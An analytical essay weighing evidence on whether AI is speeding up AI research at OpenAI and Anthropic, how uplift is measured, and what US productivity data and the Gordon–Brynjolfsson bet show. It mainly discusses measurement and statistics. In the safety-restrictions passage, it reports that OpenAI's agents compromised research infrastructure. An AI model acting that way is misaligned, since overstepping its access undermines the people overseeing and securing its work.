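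That variation makes the overall rise harder to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 39%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the agents have not improved at anything. OpenAI's September data show monitoring taking up more of the agents' work between January and August. With the success rates assumed here, a shift in the mix can't explain the whole actual rise, since 23% is below even the lower rate, but it could explain a good part. Reweighting both months to the same mix would show how much.

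In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. All of these rates are for tasks of at most eight hours, while the intern's definition includes tasks of up to a few days.

### What the intern says about the researcher

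The second goal is vaguer than the first. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn describes it as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A system that runs experiments very well but needs people to choose them would probably meet OpenAI's description but not Kahn's.

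Meeting the first goal is only weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second. Suppose OpenAI had a 95% chance of declaring the intern finished on time if it is going to reach the 2028 goal, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The second figure is high because the company wrote the definition and coding agents were improving anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 1.19, which raises the probability of reaching the 2028 goal from 30% to 34%. If OpenAI had admitted that the intern was late, that would have been much stronger evidence, cutting the probability from 30% to about 10%.

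The success rates allow a rough check of the second goal's date. In METR's logistic curve, a model's chance of success $P$ on tasks of human length $t$ implies a 50% time horizon of

$$h = t\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. For tasks of two to four hours, a typical $t$ is 2.8 hours. The steepness for OpenAI's internal tasks is unknown, so the table tries two values: 0.53, which fits Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, and 1. The last two columns extend each trend to the date when agents would complete half of such tasks unaided.

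| Steepness | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Three-day tasks (24 hours) | One-month tasks (160 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 17 minutes | 2.1 hours | 2.5 months | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| 1 | 51 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |

If an automated researcher must complete half of all month-long projects alone, OpenAI is either slightly ahead of its March 2028 date or almost a year behind, depending on a parameter nobody outside the company knows. Its models would not be able to complete even three-day tasks, which are within the intern's definition, without human help until at least mid-2027. The slower row may be more accurate, because some of the rise probably came from the mix of tasks. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than benchmark trends between June and October.

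More evidence of the following kinds, gathered by autumn 2027, would help to show whether OpenAI is on track.

| Evidence | On track | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the automated researcher | OpenAI has published task lengths, a success rate and an outside grader | The definition first appears alongside the verdict |
| Unaided success on a fixed set of tasks | About half of three-day tasks | Half of eight-hour tasks at most |
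| Human interventions | Rare on tasks of a day or less | Still present in most successful long tasks |
| Weakest type of work | Inference coding has caught up with monitoring | Inference coding remains near 25% |
| Choice of research questions | Agents' proposals do as well as researchers' in blind comparisons | Planning is still a minimal part of agents' work |

The last row probably matters most. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output in August, and OpenAI said people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Agents could therefore become very good at everything in the first four rows and OpenAI could still miss its 2028 goal, at least in Kahn's version.

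Safety restrictions could also delay the goal. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July and August after its agents compromised research infrastructure. When it then restricted work on its Astra model, computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. A restriction can therefore slow work on the most capable model while the company's total research activity hardly changes, and neither figure alone measures the resulting delay.

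### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a number, which makes it look easier to check. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

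The words "or expects" allow Anthropic to cross the threshold before any data show a doubling. That makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waited for several quarters of clear evidence would be preparing too late. But others can check an expectation only if it includes a date, such as "progress will have doubled by June 2027." Without a date, the company could keep believing its forecast for years even if progress didn't double.

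In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". At the start of November, it told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

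Cotra had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its study of Anthropic or see the unredacted version. Cotra was relying on observed progress, so the two agree on the verdict but disagree about what the evidence shows.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

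The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier period includes most of the first year of reasoning models, so it was not unusually slow for the industry.

| METR's estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index slope, main analysis | 1.9 |
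| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index slope with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | about 2 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 and 3 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Even its lower end is a substantial speed-up. Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks produce the wider range, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the same range and rightly presents it as an important limitation.

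METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the combined trend. If Anthropic was catching up after a slow start, its threshold should be harder to meet than it appears from the 1.9 figure, because the policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. If that rate were 20% above the average for March 2024 to October 2025, for example, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

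Unreleased models account for some of the difference from public charts. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which can be well before its public release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These newer models make a lasting change more plausible. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. However, outsiders can't reproduce the calculation.

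METR had more informative evidence than the index, but it says Anthropic redacted most of that evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR based its judgement of "about 2" partly on the redacted evidence, and the team was not unanimous.

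A reader therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. Its record gives some grounds for trust, because it has published findings that were awkward for AI companies and for its own earlier work. Many of its staff also did not expect this result. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, a researcher who has often written on AI timelines, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A conclusion is less likely to be wishful thinking when the people who reached it had expected a smaller number, though it could still be wrong for reasons that the redactions hide.

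### Below two or about two

The August report shows how much can depend on rounding. Brinsa describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

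Both descriptions are accurate. If the estimate of 1.97 has about the same proportional uncertainty as METR's index estimate, there is about a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Lowering the estimate by a tenth, because Anthropic suspected it was too high, reduces that chance to about a quarter. So "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible best guess, but few readers would have taken it to mean that the company saw a substantial chance of having already passed 2.

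METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the August report's main conclusion that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Whether a reading close to a threshold counts as crossing it depends on the decision rule. Here are five possible rules, applied to the index slope of 1.9.

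| Rule for meeting a threshold of 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | Not met |
| The 95% interval lies entirely above 2 | Not met; the estimate would need to be about 2.5 |
| The 95% interval includes 2 | Met |
| AI alone accounts for a doubling | Not met; AI's part is about 1.7 |
| The company expects to reach 2 | Met, if it says so |

An early warning should use a cautious rule, such as the third, because a missed warning does more harm than a false alarm. Someone testing the claim that progress has doubled should use the second. Anthropic's policy, at least as Cotra summarises it, does not specify how certain an observation must be, so the company could have reached either verdict in August without breaking its rule.

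### How much faster researchers would have to be

A doubling of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra explains why in two steps.

First, growth in effective compute has two sources: better methods, and larger training runs. If better methods supplied a share $s$ of the earlier growth, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, then methods must improve faster by a factor of

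$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

for total growth to double. With $s = 1/2$ the factor is 3, and with $s = 2/3$ it is 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it by using a range of 2 to 3.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making labour $L$ times faster speeds up the discovery of methods by a factor of $\sqrt{L}$. Discovering methods 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires labour to be 4 to 9 times faster. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the new pace for several months requires labour to be around ten times faster.

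The answer depends heavily on the weights. If labour had a weight of only a third, a threefold speed-up in methods would require labour to be 27 times faster. In the model, labour and computing power are also partial substitutes, so more thinking can always partly make up for fewer experiments.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to ten. Brinsa rightly objects that feeling 12 times more productive is different from building models 12 times faster, but in Cotra's model a twelvefold uplift is quite consistent with a doubling of progress.

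A better reason to doubt the polls is that a twelvefold uplift requires AI to speed up almost all of a person's work. If AI gives no help with a tenth of the work, that person cannot do the same work more than ten times faster, however quickly the rest goes. For a twelvefold uplift, the unaided part must take less than 8.3% of the original working time, or about 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Those 40 minutes would have to include every meeting, every wait for a training run and every decision about what to try next. This may be true of some researchers, but it is hard to believe of the average one, unless the answers describe only the tasks for which people use AI.

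### Trials, surveys and lines of code

The obvious way to measure uplift is an experiment that randomly assigns access to AI. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025 and found that AI made them 20% slower. The programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, but it no longer trusts the data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose half of all programmers become twice as fast with AI and the other half 1.2 times as fast. If the first half stays away, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.2, and this bias gets worse as the tools improve. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an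 hour, which changed who volunteered. Task times were also hard to measure, because programmers who run several agents at once can't clearly say how many hours each task took.

Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, but they depend on how accurate people's impressions are. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar complaint about a later claim that Mythos had made employees four times more productive. Redwood considers careful surveys one of the best methods available for models the public can't use, so it objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it conducted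 this one.

Code volume is easy to count, but it can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding and all other research work count equally, and AI helped only with coding, a Cobb-Douglas calculation gives an uplift of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. But if AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, output adjusted for length has grown only fourfold, and the uplift is 2. If half of that adjusted output is also code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and it contributes next to nothing, the uplift is only about 1.4.

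These methods measure different things, and their results range from a 20% slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold speed-up in October 2026. Some of that difference must come from real improvement in the models, but nobody can say how much because no one has used the same method on similar people at both dates. The same difficulty made uplift the least reliable category in the grading of *AI 2027*.

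### Crediting the speed-up to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the index slope, a speed-up of about 1.7-fold from AI alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the rest of the case is much less certain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR lacked decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

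The researchers METR interviewed explained the speed-up differently. One said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic likewise credited the identifiable advances behind Mythos Preview to human research. On this account, people started the acceleration and AI took over most of it within a year. That is possible, but the index would rise in the same way if the human advances were still producing gains.

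More experiments would not be conclusive either. OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but the company notes that its computing power had grown a great deal over the same period. It expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. If so, rising counts of code and experiments would become less and less informative about overall progress.

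A company could test directly whether AI is causing the faster pace by giving some teams its newest internal model a few months later than others and comparing their results. This would slow the company somewhat, and ideas shared between teams would blur the comparison. An easier check is to see how long the faster pace lasts. Cotra's argument implies that a fixed uplift cannot sustain it, because ideas keep getting harder to find while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. If Anthropic's index is still rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate in late 2027, without faster growth in computing power or hiring, AI's contribution has probably kept growing. If the index has slowed towards its earlier rate, the acceleration more likely came from a run of good ideas, or from an AI uplift that stopped increasing.

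## The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet on US productivity to 2029

Faster research inside AI companies matters to most people only if the wider economy eventually produces more. The standard measure of this is *labour productivity*, or economic output per hour worked. Two American economists have bet on how fast it will grow. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University expects AI to lift growth this decade, and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University does not. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson calls the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

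Gordon and Brynjolfsson registered the bet on Long Bets, a website for dated predictions. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the terms, which do not mention AI. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in the US private nonfarm business sector grows by more than 1.8% a year on average between the first quarter of 2020 and the last quarter of 2029. The sector excludes farms, government, households and nonprofit institutions, and produces about three quarters of US GDP.

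According to Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), Gordon thinks the fast productivity growth just before 2004 was a one-time gain from installing computers, and that this century's inventions matter much less than plumbing, mechanisation and electricity did. On this view, slow growth is not temporary. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) reports Gordon's suggestion that long-term growth may be coming to an end, with a return to the low growth seen before 1800. Gordon expected the pandemic to help a little by pushing firms to digitise. Productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed the rate to rise by more than 60% to win the bet.

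Brynjolfsson argues that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses in almost every industry, like electricity or the computer, and that it also speeds up discovery. In his own research, customer-service agents who started using a language model became up to 34% more productive. If an occupation accounts for 2% of all working hours, making it 34% more productive would raise national productivity only once, by about 0.7%. To add 0.7% every year, firms would have to make a similar gain in another occupation of that size each year.

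### What the remaining years need

If growth has averaged $g$ over the first $N$ years of the decade, the remaining years must average

$$\frac{10 \times 1.8 - N g}{10 - N}$$

for the whole to reach 1.8%. The latest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. They show nonfarm business productivity growing by 2.3% a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That is 27 quarters, so $N = 6.75$, and the remaining three and a quarter years need

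$$\frac{18 - 6.75 \times 2.3}{3.25} \approx 0.76\%.$$

The November figures had an average of 2.2%, which means Brynjolfsson needs growth of 0.97% a year. Most of the difference is due to rounding. Between the two releases, the Bureau revised only the third quarter of 2026, from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. That revision raises the level of productivity by about 0.3%, which adds less than 0.05 points a year to the average over 6.75 years. The unrounded average must therefore be just above 2.25%, and the growth Brynjolfsson needs is about 0.8% a year.

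That is less than the 1.1% Gordon cited for the 2010s. If growth dropped back to 1.1% immediately and stayed there, the decade would average about 1.9% and Gordon would lose.

The calculation uses the quarterly series for nonfarm business, which includes government enterprises. The bet names the narrower private series, which the Bureau publishes only annually. The two are usually within a few tenths of a point of each other, so the difference would matter only if the result were close. The starting point would also matter only then, since "from the first quarter" could include or exclude growth during that quarter.

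### A head start from the pandemic

Yearly growth in the private series shows where the cushion came from. The figures come from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and from its later update.

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 2.0% | −1.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The six years average 2.2%. Without 2020 the other five average 1.6%, and Brynjolfsson would be behind.

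Productivity jumped in 2020 partly because younger and less-educated workers were the most likely to lose their jobs. When low-output jobs disappear, the average output of the remaining jobs rises even if no worker becomes more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) tracks this effect with an index of the workforce's skill mix, which rose 2.8% in 2020 and fell only 0.8% in 2021. Syverson (2026), a University of Chicago economist and frequent coauthor of Brynjolfsson, says the rise and fall in productivity during the pandemic was probably mostly a measurement effect.

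Despite the fall, growth averaged 2.0% over 2020 to 2022, which put Brynjolfsson above the bet's threshold. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that period, so generative AI did not cause his lead at that point.

Daniel Rock, an economist who founded the consulting company Workhelix with Brynjolfsson, thinks today's productivity statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them. If so, Brynjolfsson's reasoning from 2020 would still hold, because it was about AI in general, but the bet would provide very little evidence about language models, the technology behind most of the forecasts for 2028 to 2033.

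### Explaining the growth since 2022

Brynjolfsson said in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", and estimated 2025 productivity growth at 2.7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 2.2% for the year in March and now reports 2.3%. Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was initially reported as 2.8%, closer to Brynjolfsson's estimate, but has been revised to 2.4%. Growth in 2025 was good by recent standards but slower than in 2024.

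Syverson excludes the height of the pandemic by starting in mid-2022. Productivity has since grown about 2.2% a year, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. The timing suggests that AI was not the only initial cause, because growth sped up when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. The speedup also coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes as the pandemic eased. AI could still have become the main cause later, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

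If AI were responsible, the sectors that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of firms using AI in a 2025 Census survey, weighted by employment. Heavier users did improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail sped up a great deal with little AI, and leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that this is "thin statistical ice". With so few sectors, a result that depends on dropping one of them is weak evidence, because a reason could have been found to drop any outlier that didn't fit the pattern.

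Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a rival explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and have been shedding them since. Output per hour then rises because hours fall. Labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019, while output has grown at much the same pace. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%.

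Labour-saving AI could also leave output steady and hours flat, but Luck gives two reasons to doubt that explanation. First, growth in capital has slowed too, which is odd if firms are investing heavily to replace workers. Second, across industries, six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, do not predict where hours growth slowed or productivity accelerated. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept does predict where hours growth slowed.

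The industry data end in 2024, before much of the spread of AI at work, so they are better evidence of how the acceleration began than of what is causing it now. Luck also cites a measure of efficiency from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which accounts for capital as well as labour and removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It grew 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. The two are not directly comparable, because extra equipment raises labour productivity without raising the efficiency measure. One year of data is also noisy. Even so, such slow growth in efficiency counts against the view that a technology boom is under way.

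Firms can shed only as many surplus workers as they have, so the labor-hoarding explanation can be tested. CSIS puts productivity growth at 1.3% a year before the pandemic and 2.4% since 2022. If shedding staff alone produced the extra 1.1 points for three years, firms must have started with about one surplus worker in thirty, which is believable. Three more years at the same pace would require one in fifteen, which is much less believable. If growth is still above 2% in 2028, hoarding will be hard to defend as the main cause.

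Undercounted working hours may also explain part of the acceleration, because they inflate output per hour. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) notes that the data used to correct the count of hours leave out unauthorised immigrants, who remain in the labour force. If the share of hours missing from the count had grown by one percentage point over four years, this would have added about a quarter of a point a year to measured productivity growth, more than a third of the acceleration Syverson describes.

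### How many years it takes to see a difference

From 1988 to 2024 the yearly growth rates in FRED's private series had a standard deviation of about 1.45 percentage points. In the calm stretch from 2011 to 2019 it was about 0.7. If years are independent, the average of $n$ years has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is that standard deviation, so a difference of $d$ points from a known earlier rate reaches the usual 95% threshold after

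$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2 \text{ years}.$$

The difference $d$ between growth rates of 2.2% and 1.5% is 0.7 percentage points. Telling the two rates apart would take about 4 years if the data are calm and about 17 if they are as volatile as over the whole period.

| Rise in yearly growth | Calm data (2011–19) | Volatile data (1988–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 188 years | 808 years |
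| 0.7 points (the rise since mid-2022) | 4 years | 17 years |
| 1.5 points (about the size of the 1995–2004 boom) | 1 year | 4 years |
| 5 points (the low end of what some AI enthusiasts predict) | under 1 year | under 1 year |

A real rise of the stated size would pass the test only half the time even after that many years, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as long. The four years since mid-2022 are therefore just enough on the most favourable assumption. The volatile column is probably too strict, because it treats the 2020 jump and the 2022 drop as unrelated shocks when the second partly undid the first.

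The earlier rate is also uncertain. The Bureau's 1.5% for the previous business cycle covers the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, including growth of 4.4% in 2009 and 3.3% in 2010, when firms had just cut staff in the financial crisis. From 2010 to 2019 the private series grew at about the 1.1% Gordon cited. Against that baseline the rise is 1.1 points, and detecting it in the volatile data takes 7 years instead of 17. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, so by that longer measure growth has only returned to its average after a slow spell.

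By the same arithmetic, a win for Brynjolfsson would now be only weak evidence that AI is helping. Suppose the underlying trend is 2.2% if AI is helping and 1.5% if it isn't, and growth varies from year to year as much as it has since 1988. Brynjolfsson would now win about 96% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. At the start of 2020, the chances were 81% and 26%, a ratio of about three. The odd events of 2020 removed most of the bet's value as a test, but a win for Gordon would still be informative, since it is about five times as likely without help from AI as with it.

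In August 2026, fourteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning. That looks low, because on these assumptions it implies an underlying trend of only about 1.15% a year, close to the rate in the worst decade in the series.

### Figures that change afterwards

Productivity is output divided by hours worked, and statisticians keep improving their estimates of both. Output comes from the national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis revises every September. Hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, which statisticians correct once a year using a fuller count of jobs.

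The fourth quarter of 2025 shows how much revisions can change the picture. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had risen at an annual rate of 2.8%, with output up 2.6% and hours down 0.2%, which made the quarter look like part of a boom. By November the productivity estimate had fallen to 1.2%, below the average for the 2010s. The estimate for hours had not changed, but estimated output growth had dropped to 1.0%.

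A single quarter barely changes a ten-year average, but revisions to hours worked can affect several years at once. The March release also lowered the hours worked in 2024 and most of 2025. Together with the new quarter, this raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% and reduced the growth Brynjolfsson needed over the remaining years from about 1.5% to 1.2% a year. The agreed wording doesn't specify which version of the data decides the bet. If average growth for the decade is near 1.8%, the winner may depend on whether the two economists check the data in the spring of 2030 or a year later.

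### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson warned from the start that productivity might dip before it rose. He, Rock and Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, and their paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* contains an early version of the argument. The argument is partly about accounting, and the example of a small invented firm shows how it works.

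1. The firm has 100 workers, who make 100 units a year. It buys an AI system that is of little use until someone retrains the staff and reorganises the work.
2. Ten workers spend a year on that. The firm makes 90 units, and measured productivity falls 10%. If the ten had put up an office building, the accounts would have counted it as output, but they have no entry for a better-organised firm.
3. The ten go back to production, and the new organisation lifts output to 108 units. Measured productivity jumps 20% in a year, although the firm is only 8% more productive than it was at the beginning.
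4. Output stays at 108, and growth returns to zero.

Measures that count capital as an input are wrong again in step 3. The accounts leave out the new organisation, which is a kind of capital, so its contribution is counted as efficiency.

Critics can fairly object that defenders of this theory can excuse any weak result, since they can read slow growth as a sign that firms are still investing and fast growth as a sign that the benefits have begun to arrive. Syverson nearly concedes this when he writes that even persistently slow measured growth, with AI in wide use, would not show that AI has no effect. With Brynjolfsson and Rock, he found that for other technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade. A dip that long could outlast the bet and most forecasts about AI.

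Researchers could still test the theory by measuring changes in hidden investment, which slows measured growth only while it is increasing. If the firm kept ten workers on reorganisation every year, its measured productivity would stay low but grow normally. For the J-curve to hide 0.7 points of growth a year for five years, the share of working time spent on uncounted preparation for AI would have to rise by about 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 1.4 hours in a 40-hour week. Employers could report such an increase in a survey. If they reported only ten extra minutes a week, the J-curve could not explain a shortfall of 0.7 points a year.

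It also implies that firms that reorganised in 2023 should at first look worse than their competitors, then pull ahead before firms that reorganised in 2026 do. A believer can make this a testable forecast by naming the firms and dates in advance.

Brynjolfsson has partly done this by dating the start of the harvest to 2025. If he is right, productivity growth in 2027 to 2029 should be at least as fast as it has been since mid-2022. A return to 1.1% growth would count against the harvest claim, but he would still win the $400.

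### Forecasts for later windows

Goldman Sachs has forecast that AI will boost growth from 2027 to 2034. The bet covers only three of those eight years and combines them with seven earlier ones, so its result will be nearly useless for checking the forecast. A better check would compare growth from the start of 2027 with a baseline chosen before then. Eight years of data are enough to detect a rise in annual growth of about half a percentage point if growth is as steady as in the 2010s, or about one point if it is as volatile as in the full series. A smaller boost could be real but undetectable in 2034.

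This matters for government budgets because in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official forecasts for Congress, built an AI-related productivity gain into its baseline for the first time, according to CSIS. By the office's rule of thumb, 0.1 points of extra growth a year reduces federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. Confirming an increase that small would take 188 years of calm data, so Congress will have spent the money long before anyone knows whether the increase happened. CSIS warns that borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher if the recent acceleration fades. At $300 billion per 0.1 points, that implies growth about 0.7 points a year below the baseline, so the full $2.2 trillion applies only if the baseline assumes that the whole acceleration will last.

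In 2026, economists made separate growth forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This separates two things that the bet combines: how good AI will become and how much the economy will respond. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 2.5% with moderate progress and 4% with rapid progress. If progress is rapid and growth is 2.5%, the forecaster overestimated how much the economy would respond, an error that a single unconditional forecast of 2.5% would not have revealed because it would have matched the outcome.

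The drawback is that only one of the three forecasts can be scored, and, as with the solar scenarios, somebody has to define the conditions beforehand. The definitions should not refer to economic growth, because a weak economy would then count as evidence that AI had been slow.

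## Nordhaus's tests for an economic transformation

Gordon and Brynjolfsson disagree about roughly one percentage point of growth a year. Some forecasters expect far more dramatic change from AI, with machines doing nearly all work and the economy growing by at least 20% a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) proposed tests of whether such a change is coming.

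Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which progress in information technology and AI makes economic growth rise faster and faster. He dates it to when growth passes 20% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets a higher bar for "explosive growth" of more than 30% a year for the whole world. The American economy normally grows by 2% or 3% a year.

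### Why substitution decides the question

The model and figures below come from Nordhaus (2017), a full draft with the same title. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but overall growth did not rise sharply. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect on growth depends on how easily firms can replace them with information.

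Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, write out what it implies for incomes. If $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of income going to AI capital and to labour, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the cost of using the capital for a year, then

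$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} \propto \left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma-1}.$$

Suppose the capital becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If $\sigma$ is 1.25, firms use 2.4 times as much of it per worker, and their spending on it rises by 19% relative to wages. If $\sigma$ is 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13%. In the second case, as information technology keeps getting cheaper, its share of the economy becomes negligible, and the rate of growth depends on everything else.

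Nordhaus puts this into a standard growth model. Firms make output from labour and capital, households save a fixed share of it, and all technical progress makes capital more productive, at a rate $h$. If $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, output grows at

$$g_Y = \alpha\,(h + g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,g_L,$$

where $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of capital and labour. With $\sigma$ below 1, $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero and growth per person dies out. With $\sigma$ exactly 1, $\alpha$ stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With $\sigma$ above 1, $\alpha$ rises towards 100%. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, part of that output becomes new capital, and growth has no upper limit.

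In Nordhaus's numerical example, labour is constant, $h$ is 10% a year and $\sigma$ is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income is falling towards zero. Someone watching for falling wages would therefore miss this singularity.

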